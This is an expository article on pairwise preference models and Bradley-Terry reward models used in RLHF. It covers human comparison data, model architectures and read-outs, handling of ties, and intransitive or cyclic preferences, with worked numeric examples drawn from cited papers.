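# Pairwise preference models: how a model that compares two responses to a prompt is built and trained from human comparisons

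## Human comparisons and the Bradley-Terry reward model

A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two candidate responses and returns the probability that a person would prefer the first response to the second. For example, a prompt might ask for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. If the first response opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and the second opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", the model should return a probability well above one half, because only the first poem follows the instruction.

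Both poems come from Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (latest edition September 2026). A language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) wrote both, but Lambert left the rule about the letter g out of the prompt for the second. A simple program could check that rule. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows a pair that is harder to judge, two poems about an optimistic goldfish by two leading language models, and asks the audience which is better. No program can look up the answer, so developers who want better poems collect human judgments and fit a model to them.

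Each data point is a comparison, which consists of a prompt x, two responses y1 and y2, and a label that records which response an annotator preferred. Practitioners call the preferred response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert points out that "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown. Both responses may be wrong, but a model can still learn from the comparison. Annotators sometimes also rate how strong their preference is. In Anthropic's early work, they used an eight-point scale between the two responses, but the researchers reduced the ratings to a binary label before training.

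### Why annotators compare instead of grading

Annotators can also score one response at a time, from 1 to 5, but they then have to decide what a 4 means. Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* when they labelled chatbot answers to people's worries about vaccines. In trials within the team, they could not consistently distinguish "well tailored" from "very well tailored". They then ran both schemes in parallel and assigned crowdworkers to one or the other at random. Annotators agreed on 57.3% of labels when they compared two responses, and on 44.2% when they scored one response at a time. Ties account for part of the gap. Scoring left 19.5% of pairs tied, while direct comparison left 8.5% tied, and a tie discards any small difference the annotator noticed. The choice of annotators mattered at least as much as the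 scheme. In a second round, the researchers invited back only the top 8% of workers and paid them more, and agreement on comparisons rose to 73.2%.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1927 observation by the psychologist Louis Thurstone that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they put an absolute value on one. For each of 30 legal tasks, the researchers prompted a language model to write documents at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order in advance. Practising attorneys then judged the documents in two ways, by awarding points against an itemised rubric and by picking the better of two. The order from the comparisons had a mean rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the rubrics (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation). Comparing also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

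The gap is very large, but a correlation over three levels is a coarse measure, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The result for single judgments is less impressive, with an individual comparison favouring the intended winner 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the rubric. Comparisons seem to gain most of their strength only when many are aggregated, which the models below do.

Smaller tests in other fields had similar results. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), crowdworkers were right 73% of the time when they sorted students' short answers into categories and 86% of the time when they compared the same answers. Reliability, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.66 for sorting and 0.80 for comparing. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had experts judge paintings by rating and by comparing them, and found higher agreement for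 comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. The gain was largest for overall quality, the vaguest criterion. This fits the idea that comparing helps most where nobody can say exactly what a score means.

Comparing responses also changes what people notice. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected annotators' written reasons for their judgments. People who ranked two responses wrote about the differences between them, such as one being "a bit unnatural" next to the other. People who rated responses mostly explained why each was good, and gave both high marks. For some pairs the ratings and the ranking contradicted each other, so ratings shouldn't be treated as just noisier comparisons.

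One reason grades drift, according to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that every grade depends on a baseline in the annotator's mind, whereas a comparison makes the baseline explicit. The drawback of comparisons, they add, is that a binary label carries at most one bit, however long the two responses are, so a model can easily attribute the preference to an incidental feature of the text.

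### The preference probability

Because annotators disagree, the model should estimate a preference probability, written P(y1 ≻ y2 | x), rather than return only a verdict. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers y1 to y2 given the prompt x.

A case adapted from one of their examples shows how the averaging works. Let the annotators fall into three groups of equal size. The first group always prefers y1, and the other two are indifferent and pick at random. Then

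P(y1 ≻ y2 | x) = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

A preference probability of two thirds for y1 could mean that two thirds of people always prefer y1, or that every person chooses y1 two times in three. The probability also depends on the population, so attorneys and crowdworkers may well have different probabilities for the same two documents.

If someone must choose between the two responses, P(y1 ≻ y2 | x) and P(y2 ≻ y1 | x) add up to 1. Munos and colleagues call this property antisymmetry and assume it throughout.

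These probabilities have to be estimated from the labels in a dataset, which often has only one label for each pair. Each label is like one flip of a biased coin. A model can recover the bias only by pooling evidence from many similar pairs, so every method has to make some assumption about how pairs are related.

### One score for each response

The usual assumption is that each response has a quality of its own and that the preference probability depends only on the two qualities. It comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Each item i has a strength p_i greater than zero, and

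P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

An item with twice the strength of its rival wins two times in three. Because strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network, one writes p_i = exp(r_i) and lets the score r_i be any real number. Dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(r_i) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

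A Bradley-Terry reward model is a language model that computes such a score for text. In the standard construction, which Lambert sets out in code, developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) into a single number. The input is the prompt together with one response. The output is r(x, y). To compare two responses, one runs the model twice and computes

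P(y1 ≻ y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)).

Suppose the first goldfish poem scores 1.2 and the second 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, so the model estimates that 73% of annotators would prefer the first. The difference is also the log-odds of the preference, log(p / (1 − p)). Here 0.73 / 0.27 is about 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1.

Nobody tells the model that a poem deserves 1.2. Training works by maximum likelihood, that is, by adjusting the model's parameters until the labels that annotators actually gave become as probable as possible. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the loss on a single comparison is

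−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. If the annotator chose the first poem, the loss in the example is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the annotator chose the second, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31. The size of the correction follows the same pattern. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is minus the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, so a surprising label pulls the two scores apart (or back together) with a force of 0.73 and an expected one with a force of only 0.27.

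The formula and the loss depend only on the difference between two scores, and both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. If we add 100 to every score for the goldfish prompt, the poems score 101.2 and 100.2, but the difference is still 1, the probability is still 0.73, and the loss is unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt. Doubling the original scores to 2.4 and 0.4, however, raises the probability to σ(2) = 0.88 and changes the loss.

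In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) note that a very good response to one prompt may therefore score 1 while a mediocre response to another scores 100. They also warn that score differences are not comparable across prompts. This does not follow from the formula, under which a difference of 1 means the same odds for every prompt, but it is plausible as a description of trained models, especially for large gaps. Once the preferred response leads by about 7, the model's predicted probability for that preference exceeds 0.999, and the loss is nearly the same for a gap of 7 as for a gap of 1,000.

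### What the trained model does

The simplest use is ranking. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A model that compares two responses doesn't score them individually, so *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used a knockout tournament. With four candidates, the model compares the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and then the two winners with each other. A tournament among m candidates takes m − 1 comparisons.

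Each match in that tournament also produces a new labelled pair without an annotator. Zhao and colleagues sampled eight summaries for each Reddit post, used the preference model to pick winners and losers, and trained their summariser to put more probability on the winners. The preference model thus makes it possible to label new text using a fixed set of human comparisons.

The best-known use of such a model is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic recipe Lambert describes, developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards the kinds of response that score well. The language model in this last step is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution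 over responses to a prompt. RLHF dominated the field in early 2023. According to Lambert, it is now one of several training stages, alongside instruction training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and is used mainly for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

A pairwise model can also supply the reward, but it needs a second response for comparison. Munos and colleagues draw one response from the policy under training and a second from another policy, and use the probability that the first is preferred to the second as the reward.

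### Two meanings of "preference model"

The literature uses "preference model" for two different things. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant uses it for a model that gives a single response a score. Kutalev and Markoff do the same, and Lambert adds "Preference Model" in brackets after "Bradley-Terry RM" in one list. Munos and colleagues reserve the term for a model that takes two responses. Here, "pairwise preference model" or "pairwise model" means a model that takes two responses, and "reward model" means a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response one score.

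The word "pairwise" is ambiguous because a Bradley-Terry reward model also learns from pairs. Its loss compares two responses, but the model takes each one as a separate input. A pairwise preference model takes both responses in the same input, so its computation on one can depend on the wording of the other.

Learning from comparisons predates both kinds of language-model judge. Kaufmann and colleagues date preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent 2011 papers, which learned behaviour directly from comparisons. Later work, most influentially a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, instead learned a reward function from the comparisons and used it to train behaviour. Language-model developers adopted that design.

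The two-response form appeared in this setting in 2023. In May, Zhao and colleagues trained two judges on the same human comparisons of summaries. One read a single summary and answered "Good" or "Bad", and the other read two and answered "A" or "B". They expected the second to do better because the annotators had also compared summaries. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, built PairRanker, better known by the name of its released version, PairRM, to choose among the outputs of eleven language models. They argued that good models produce responses that differ only subtly, and that even people struggle to judge such responses without seeing them side by side. But the ranker's labels came from automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer, so the paper provides evidence about the architecture and not about human preference.

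Both of these projects used the pairwise model mainly to pick winners. Munos and colleagues, in a paper first circulated in December 2023, based all of policy training on it. They sought a policy whose responses would not lose on average to those of any other policy, which game theory calls a Nash equilibrium. They also dropped the assumption that each response has its own score, which allows for circular preferences.

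## Input, architecture and output of a pairwise preference model

A pairwise preference model starts by joining the prompt and both responses into one piece of text. For the goldfish poems, the text might contain the request for a poem, then the label "response A" and the first poem, then the label "response B" and the second. The model is usually a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits the text into tokens and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors again and again, using information from other tokens. Finally, a small read-out turns one or more of the finished vectors into a single number s, the log-odds that a person would prefer the first response:

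P(y1 ≻ y2 | x) = σ(s(x, y1, y2)).

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for both kinds of model. A Bradley-Terry reward model is the special case where s = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

### What joint encoding allows

Transformer layers move information between tokens by attention. For each token, the layer computes a weight for every token it has access to and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the token's own vector. The weights depend on the vectors, so a token can draw mostly on one related word hundreds of positions away. In joint encoding, both responses are in the same text, so tokens in one response can draw on tokens in the other.

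Suppose someone asks how much to feed a goldfish, and two answers are identical except that one recommends as much food as the fish eats in two minutes and the other as much as it eats in twenty. With joint encoding, the vector for "twenty" can take in information from the matching "two", and later layers can use this difference. A reward model processes each answer without access to the other, so it cannot pick out the detail on which the choice depends. Both models still need some knowledge of goldfish.

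Joint encoding allows the network to compare the two responses directly but doesn't force it to. A pairwise model could also learn to score each response separately, much as a reward model does, and subtract one score from the other.

In a bidirectional encoder, every token can attend to every other token, so the vectors for each response can reflect the other response. Most chat models are decoders with causal attention, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the second response's vectors can reflect the other response. Designers take the output from these models at the end of the text, because only that position can attend to the whole text. Zhang and colleagues give the asymmetry between the responses as one reason why swapping them can change the prediction.

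Jiang and colleagues expected separate scoring to work worst on short responses, where a few words can make a large difference in helpfulness or harm. Their tests, which used automatic quality measures, fit that expectation. On news summaries of about 70 words, their PairRanker improved on the underlying model's default output by 6.4%, and SummaReranker, which reads one candidate at a time, by 5.8%. On translations of about 31 words, the gains were 6.1% and 0.6%. But SummaReranker also had a different output layer, so joint encoding may not explain the whole gap.

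### PairRanker and its two scores

PairRanker uses DeBERTa-v3-large, a bidirectional encoder with about 400 million parameters, which is small for a language model. Special tokens mark where the prompt, the first candidate and the second candidate begin. Jiang and colleagues use the last layer's vectors at these tokens to represent the prompt and the two candidates.

The read-out joins the prompt's vector to the first candidate's vector and passes the result through a small five-layer network, which returns a score. The same network scores the second candidate in the same way. The first score minus the second is the ranker's confidence that the first candidate is better. Jiang and colleagues tried other combinations of vectors, such as leaving out the prompt's, and found that joining the prompt's vector to the candidate's worked best.

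This subtraction resembles the one in the Bradley-Terry model, but each score applies only within its pair. The same poem could score 1 when compared with one response and −2 when compared with another, because its vector depends on the whole text, including the other response.

With ideal scores, the difference is twice the log-odds of the preference, because training treats each score as a separate yes-or-no prediction of whether that candidate wins. If the first poem has a 73% chance of winning, the ideal scores are 1 for the first poem and −1 for the second, since σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−1) = 0.27. Their difference is 2, and σ(2) = 0.88. The doubling doesn't change which candidate the model picks, but getting a probability from the difference requires halving it before applying σ.

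Zhang and colleagues later described this design as a classifier that reads the last token, but the original paper uses the three markers. The PairRM that the LLM-Blender project released for download is a later model than the one in the paper's experiments. It has the same encoder, but the project trained it on six datasets of human preferences. According to its model card, *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, it still returns a score for each candidate.

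### Answering with a letter

A language model already has an output layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token. Zhao and colleagues used this layer for their summary judge, which answers "A" or "B". They built the judge on T5, a Google model that reads text with a bidirectional encoder and writes its answer with a decoder. Their tournament only needed a winner, so they used the letter itself.

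Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, used the probability of writing "A" as the preference probability. A token used this way is called a label token. They used the same format for dialogue, replacing the word "summary" with "response".

Liu and colleagues also showed how to get a score for a single response out of a pairwise model. They fix a baseline response y_b, give it a score of 0, and define

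r(x, y) = log(p / (1 − p)), where p = P(y ≻ y_b | x).

A poem that beats the baseline with probability 0.73 therefore gets a score of 1. In practice, the baseline was a random response from the language model being improved. The formula relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. If that assumption fails, the same responses could rank differently against a different baseline.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, applied the label-token idea to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model with causal attention. Their input has the form

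[CONTEXT] x [RESPONSE A] y1 [RESPONSE B] y2

and the model learns to continue it with A or B. With pA and pB for the probabilities of the two letters, they compute

P(y1 ≻ y2 | x) = pA / (pA + pB).

The division matters when the model gives some probability to other tokens. If pA is 0.60, pB is 0.30 and other tokens have the remaining 0.10, the formula gives 0.67, while Liu and colleagues' method gives 0.60. Training pushes nearly all the probability onto the two letters, so the methods should agree closely for a well-trained model. They can differ a lot for a model that has been prompted but not trained to compare responses.

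The ratio also has a simple form inside the network. For each token t, the output layer computes a logit z_t, an unbounded number. To get the token's probability, the model divides exp(z_t) by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. That sum appears in both pA and pB, so it cancels:

pA / (pA + pB) = exp(zA) / (exp(zA) + exp(zB)) = σ(zA − zB).

The log-odds are thus the difference between two logits. The model computes both logits in a single pass over both responses, whereas a Bradley-Terry model scores each response separately.

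### A single logit

Munos and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that it is an expert rater of summaries and ask it to answer 1 or 2 to indicate the better one. The text and the two summaries follow, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary -". They then take the logit of one arbitrarily chosen token at the last position and pass it through σ, rather than comparing the probabilities of "1" and "2".

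Before training, this number can't be used to judge which summary is better, because a language model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit would leave the model's predictions unchanged but move σ(z) for a token with logit 0 from 0.50 to 0.99. Training on human comparisons turns the chosen logit into the log-odds of a preference. The instruction may still help, because the vector behind the logit can already contain information about which summary is better.

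Munos and colleagues built their reward model in nearly the same way. Its input contains the text and one summary, and its score is again the logit of an arbitrary token. The two models can therefore share a base network and a type of read-out, so comparing them is more informative than comparing, say, PairRanker with a much larger reward model.

For evaluation, they gave the same instruction to PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model, without training it on the comparisons. This time they used the written answers. They drew 2,000 samples, each with a prompt and one response from each of two policies, and divided the number of "1" answers by the total number of "1" and "2" answers. The result estimates how often one policy beats the other across many prompts, not the preference probability for a particular pair.

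### New head or label token

Zhang and colleagues criticise the choice of template and read-out in pairwise models as ad hoc, and propose a model that embeds each response separately. The criticism seems fair for the templates, since the definition of a preference probability gives no reason to choose "Preferred Summary -" over "[RESPONSE B]". The read-outs, however, are more alike than they appear.

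Let h be the finished vector at the last position. In a typical language model, the output layer stores a vector w_t for each token t, and the logit z_t is the dot product w_t · h, a weighted sum of the numbers in h. The log-odds are then

- s = (w_A − w_B) · h for two label tokens,
- s = w_t · h for a single logit,
- s = w · h for a new linear classification head.

All three read-outs compute the log-odds as a weighted sum of the same numbers, and they differ mainly in where the weights come from. A new head usually starts with random weights, while the other two read-outs take theirs from the pretrained output layer. PairRanker's head is larger and nonlinear, and it uses vectors from several positions.

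Replacing a pretrained model's output layer with a new head keeps what the layers below learned in pretraining, including their knowledge of language and of subjects such as goldfish. Dong and colleagues did this for their Bradley-Terry reward model. The new head's output is arbitrary until training starts.

Using label tokens also keeps the model's existing output layer, so Dong and colleagues could treat preference modelling as another instruction-following task and train the model to predict the right letter. A chat model may give sensible answers even before this training, because it has already learned to answer questions that offer a choice. In the formula, this means w_A − w_B may already point in a useful direction.

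This means training can start from a prompted model. Munos and colleagues propose prompting a language model much as one would instruct a human annotator, then refining it with supervised learning on human comparisons. In Dong and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 with prompting alone scored within five percentage points of their trained pairwise model on ordinary chat pairs, but at least 18 points lower on difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

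A classification head must be trained before it can compare responses, but a prompt can still help. The developer can put the instruction in the input and train the head to extract the answer from h. The developer can also use a prompted model to label a batch of pairs, then train the head on those labels before using any human ones.

All this favours the label token as a starting point, but the advantage may be small by the end of training. A linear head on a model of Llama 3 8B's size has about four thousand weights, and a large set of comparisons should be enough to fit them. The label token therefore probably helps most when human comparisons are scarce. The published designs differ in base model, size and data, so their results don't isolate the effect of the read-out.

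### Room for two responses

A joint input has to hold the prompt and both responses. With a prompt of 500 tokens and responses of 1,000 tokens each, a pairwise model needs room for 2,500 tokens plus a few labels, while a reward model, which reads one response at a time, needs room for 1,500. If the text is too long for the model's context window, the developer has to cut it.

Cutting the joined text at the end would remove part of the second response and leave the first intact, making the comparison unfair. PairRanker therefore limits each part separately. The model card for LLM-Blender's pair ranker gives limits of 128 tokens for the prompt and 128 for each response, or 384 in total. This was enough for much of the paper's dataset, where prompts averaged 20 tokens and responses 66. The later reward-model version allows 1,224 tokens for the prompt and 412 for each response, or 2,048 in total,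 but it still could not distinguish two long essays that differ only in their final paragraphs.

Larger decoders can take longer inputs, but length can still constrain training. Dong and colleagues packed their training examples into blocks of 3,072 tokens. Their policy could generate responses of up to 2,048 tokens, so two responses of the maximum length wouldn't fit in one block.

### Adding rubrics and ties

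Because the input is text, a developer can add a rubric, a written description of what counts as a good response. Dong and colleagues mention this but leave it for future work. The model would then estimate a preference given both the prompt and the rubric, so a short poem might win under a rubric about brevity and lose under one about imagery.

An instruction-following model may be able to apply a new rubric without further training, but a small encoder with a new head would have to learn to follow rubrics from comparisons labelled under several of them. If every training example contained the same rubric, either kind of model could learn to ignore it.

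A pairwise model needs a different output to represent ties, because a single probability of 0.5 could mean either a tie or an even split between annotators. Jiang and colleagues allowed for ties when they asked ChatGPT to compare candidates for their evaluation, giving it four options: A is better, B is better, both are good, or both are bad.

A label-token model could use the same approach, with a third letter C for a tie. Say that it gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. If an annotator who sees a tie would pick at random when forced to choose, half of the tie probability goes to each response:

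P(y1 ≻ y2 | x) = 0.5 + 0.2 / 2 = 0.6.

The second response gets 0.4, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The formula pA / (pA + pB), which drops C, would give the first response 0.625 because it estimates the preference only among people who have one.

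## Which preferences a pairwise model can represent and a single score cannot

A pairwise model can return any log-odds for any pair of responses, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model can return only the difference between two scores. For example, ten candidate responses to a prompt form 45 pairs. A pairwise model that respects antisymmetry can still give each pair its own probability. A reward model has only ten scores to cover all 45 pairs, and only nine are free, since adding a constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged. Having fewer numbers to learn helps when data are scarce, but it means the reward model cannot represent some patterns of preference.

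### What Bradley-Terry assumes

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state what must be true of annotators for the formula to hold. Every response to a prompt has one fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows the same bell-shaped curve, a standard logistic distribution, for every pair of responses. The annotator picks the first response when its advantage in utility outweighs any bias towards the second, which happens with probability σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)).

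The logistic curve is the least important of these assumptions. Replacing it with a cumulative normal curve gives the similar model that Thurstone proposed in 1927. The assumption that there is a single utility, with disagreement as random variation around it, matters much more. If half the annotators want short poems and the other half want long ones, their biases depend systematically on length, and this assumption fails.

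Because the log-odds are a difference between scores, they add up along a chain of responses:

s(A, C) = s(A, B) + s(B, C).

Under a single score, if A beats B with log-odds of 1 (a probability of 0.73) and B beats C with the same log-odds, then A must beat C with log-odds of 2 (a probability of 0.88). Preferences must therefore be transitive, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, C cannot be favored over A.

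The addition rule also excludes some preferences that contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.73, as before, but A beats C with probability only 0.60. The majority of annotators still ranks A first, B second and C third, but no three scores give these probabilities. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) likewise notes that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive.

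In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that component using a result from game theory, which splits log-odds into a difference between scores and a cyclic remainder. For three responses, each response's score is the average of its log-odds against all three, counting zero against itself. In the example, A's log-odds are 1 against B and 0.41 against C, so its score is (0 + 1 + 0.41) / 3 = 0.47. B's score is 0 and C's is −0.47. The scores account for 0.47 of A's lead over B, and the other 0.53 is cyclic. For A against C, the scores give A a lead of 0.94 and the cyclic part reduces it by 0.53, leaving 0.41. A still wins because the score part is larger than the cyclic part. If the cyclic part were larger, C would beat A and the preferences would form a cycle.

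A pairwise model can learn both the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences, while a Bradley-Terry model has no cyclic part. Huang and colleagues build a pairwise model that uses embeddings to represent the cyclic part separately.

### A cycle from three groups of annotators

Cycles can arise even when no annotator has circular preferences. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three equal groups of annotators. The first group always prefers y2 to y1, the second always prefers y1 to y3, and the third always prefers y3 to y2. On the other two pairs, each group's members pick at random. By the earlier calculation for three groups, the population prefers y2 to y1, y1 to y3 and y3 to y2, each with probability 2/3. Whichever response a developer selects, two thirds of annotators prefer one of the others to it.

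Suppose the dataset contains many labels for all three pairs, in equal numbers. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, because any lead that improves the fit on one pair makes it worse elsewhere. The model then predicts 0.5 for every pair, and its loss is log 2 = 0.693. A pairwise model can predict 2/3 in the right direction each time, for a loss of

−(2/3 × log 2/3 + 1/3 × log 1/3) = 0.637.

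Giving each response in a pair a 50% chance of winning results in a loss of 0.693. No model can get below 0.637, because the remaining loss comes from disagreement among the annotators. The small gap between these two numbers is therefore all the improvement possible on these pairs. A pairwise model that picks the likelier winner agrees with 67% of labels. A strict ranking agrees with only 56%, because it can follow the majority on only two of the three pairs.

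One might object that these annotators are odd. Someone in the first group has no preference between y1 and y3, or between y3 and y2, but always prefers y2 to y1. Munos and colleagues also give a version with three annotators who each have a complete ranking:

- y3, then y1, then y2
- y2, then y3, then y1
- y1, then y2, then y3

Two of the three prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1, so each of these preferences has probability 2/3 and together they again form a cycle. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet formalised. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writing on church elections.

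The paradox cannot occur if more than half of the annotators share one complete ranking, because the majority preferences then follow that ranking on every pair and cannot form a cycle.

When the groups are nearly equal in size, small changes in the population can also reverse the scores. In the example with three groups, y1 scores highest if the first group is slightly smaller than the others, and y2 does if it is slightly larger. A policy trained only to maximise the score would switch from always writing y1 to always writing y2. Munos and colleagues cite this as a reason to train towards a Nash equilibrium.

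### How the choice of pairs changes the scores

Now suppose that the annotators compare y1 with y2 and y2 with y3, but never y1 with y3. Bradley-Terry can fit both pairs perfectly. The score of y2 is log 2 above that of y1, and the score of y3 is log 2 above that of y2. The lead of y3 over y1 is therefore log 4, and the model predicts that y3 beats y1 with probability σ(log 4) = 0.8. The true probability is 1/3. Leaving out a different pair puts a different response first:

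| Pairs in the data | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 with y2, y2 with y3 | y3, y2, y1 | y3 over y1: 0.8 | 1/3 |
| y1 with y2, y1 with y3 | y2, y1, y3 | y2 over y3: 0.8 | 1/3 |
| y1 with y3, y2 with y3 | y1, y3, y2 | y1 over y2: 0.8 | 1/3 |

This cannot be detected from the training data, because the loss on the two pairs they contain is 0.637, the best possible value. On the missing pair, the loss is 1.147, much worse than the 0.693 from predicting 0.5.

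Even when every pair is present, the scores can change with how often each response is sampled. Suppose the policy generates y2 half of the time and y1 and y3 a quarter of the time each. The fitted model now ranks y3 first and gives it a 58% chance of beating y1. Munos and colleagues prove that a fitted Bradley-Terry model always reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses sampled for training. Sampling y2 more often raises y3's average because y3 usually beats y2 but not y1. Munos and colleagues also prove that if Bradley-Terry cannot match the true preferences, some other mix of the same responses will produce different scores.

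In theory, a pairwise model doesn't have this problem, because its ideal output for a pair is the share of annotators who prefer the first response, however often the pair appears in the data. Munos and colleagues therefore expect pairwise models to depend much less on the policy that generated the data. They suggest that developers could keep such a model as the policy changes and train it further on new comparisons, whereas they would have to retrain a reward model from scratch.

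The proof applies only where Bradley-Terry fails. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that Bradley-Terry training minimises the average divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears. If some set of scores matches every true probability, the divergence is zero for every pair and the weights no longer matter. The prediction of 0.8 in the example would then have been correct.

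The comparisons must also connect the responses. If annotators compare y1 with y2 and y3 with y4 but never across the pairs, adding 5 to the scores of both y1 and y2 leaves the loss unchanged, so the data cannot determine whether y1 is better than y3. In a neural network, the scores of similar texts depend on the same parameters, so shared features can connect comparisons even when no response appears twice.

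The pairwise model has no data on the missing pair either. If it is trained only on comparisons of y1 with y2 and y2 with y3, its training loss is the same whether it predicts 0.8, 0.5 or 1/3 for y3 over y1. Its prediction depends on how the network generalises, and could easily be the same wrong 0.8. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with finite data or an imperfect network, the learned model may still depend on how the responses were sampled. This is almost always the situation with language models, because they keep producing responses that nobody has compared.

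Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of fitting Bradley-Terry scores to preferences that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, using synthetic data for which they knew the true probabilities. One set of preferences followed Bradley-Terry, and the other departed from it but had the same best-fitting scores. With 128 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.07 for the first set and 0.10 for the second. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors fell to 0.03 and 0.07. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so more data improved the scores but could not remove the error that comes from probabilities no scores can match.

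Pukdee and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on the dataset used for training. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets and tested them all on responses from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Accuracy was 82.2% for the model trained on UltraFeedback, 78.4% for the one trained on SHP, and 74 to 75% for the two trained on datasets with many safety questions. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so a single score could fit all of them, and cycles cannot account for the differences in accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the differences partly to how well each dataset covers the test responses, though different labelling standards may also contribute. A pairwise model trained on safety questions would probably also be less accurate on general instructions.

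If a developer draws the chosen response from one source and the rejected response independently from another, a single score always fits the data. The preference probabilities follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and the score of a response is the log of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second.

For example, suppose a strong model writes poem A with probability 0.3 and poem B with probability 0.1, and a weak model writes them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. In the dataset, A is chosen over B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and B is chosen over A with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so A wins six of every seven comparisons between them. The scores are log(0.3/0.1) = log 3 for A and log(0.1/0.2) = log 0.5 for B. Their difference is log 6, and σ(log 6) = 6/7.

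When the chosen response is made by editing the rejected one, the two responses are no longer independent. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning that Bradley-Terry may not fit, though preferences can still follow Bradley-Terry when the responses are dependent.

### Do judgments of responses form cycles?

Detecting a cycle requires comparing every pair among three responses to the same prompt. Ordinary preference data rarely include all these comparisons because, as Sun and colleagues point out, annotators typically compare each response with only one other. A dataset could contain no visible cycles even if the population it came from has many circular preferences. There is therefore little direct evidence about cycles in human judgments of responses, and most published rates come from language models used as judges.

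Those rates are hard to interpret without a baseline for noise, because a set of close calls can look like a weak real cycle. Suppose each pair gets one label. If three responses are equally good and the labels are random, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so 25% of triples look circular. Responses that follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, still produce a cycle 13% of the time. In the example with three groups, where the cycle is real, the rate is 33%.

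In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare the outputs of other language models, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, about 4% of triples were intransitive when the three models differed clearly in quality, and 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% however similar the models were, not far from what random choices would produce. They suggest that the weaker judge couldn't tell the outputs apart and that its biases decided the result. They found that position bias contributed to the intransitivity but did not explain all of it.

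The increase among similar models suggests that many of these cycles involve near-ties. Xu and colleagues note that the count also exaggerates them. If A certainly beats B and B certainly beats C, a probability of 0.49 for A over C counts as a full violation, just as a probability of 0 does. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure how far the judge's probabilities depart from those Bradley-Terry would imply.

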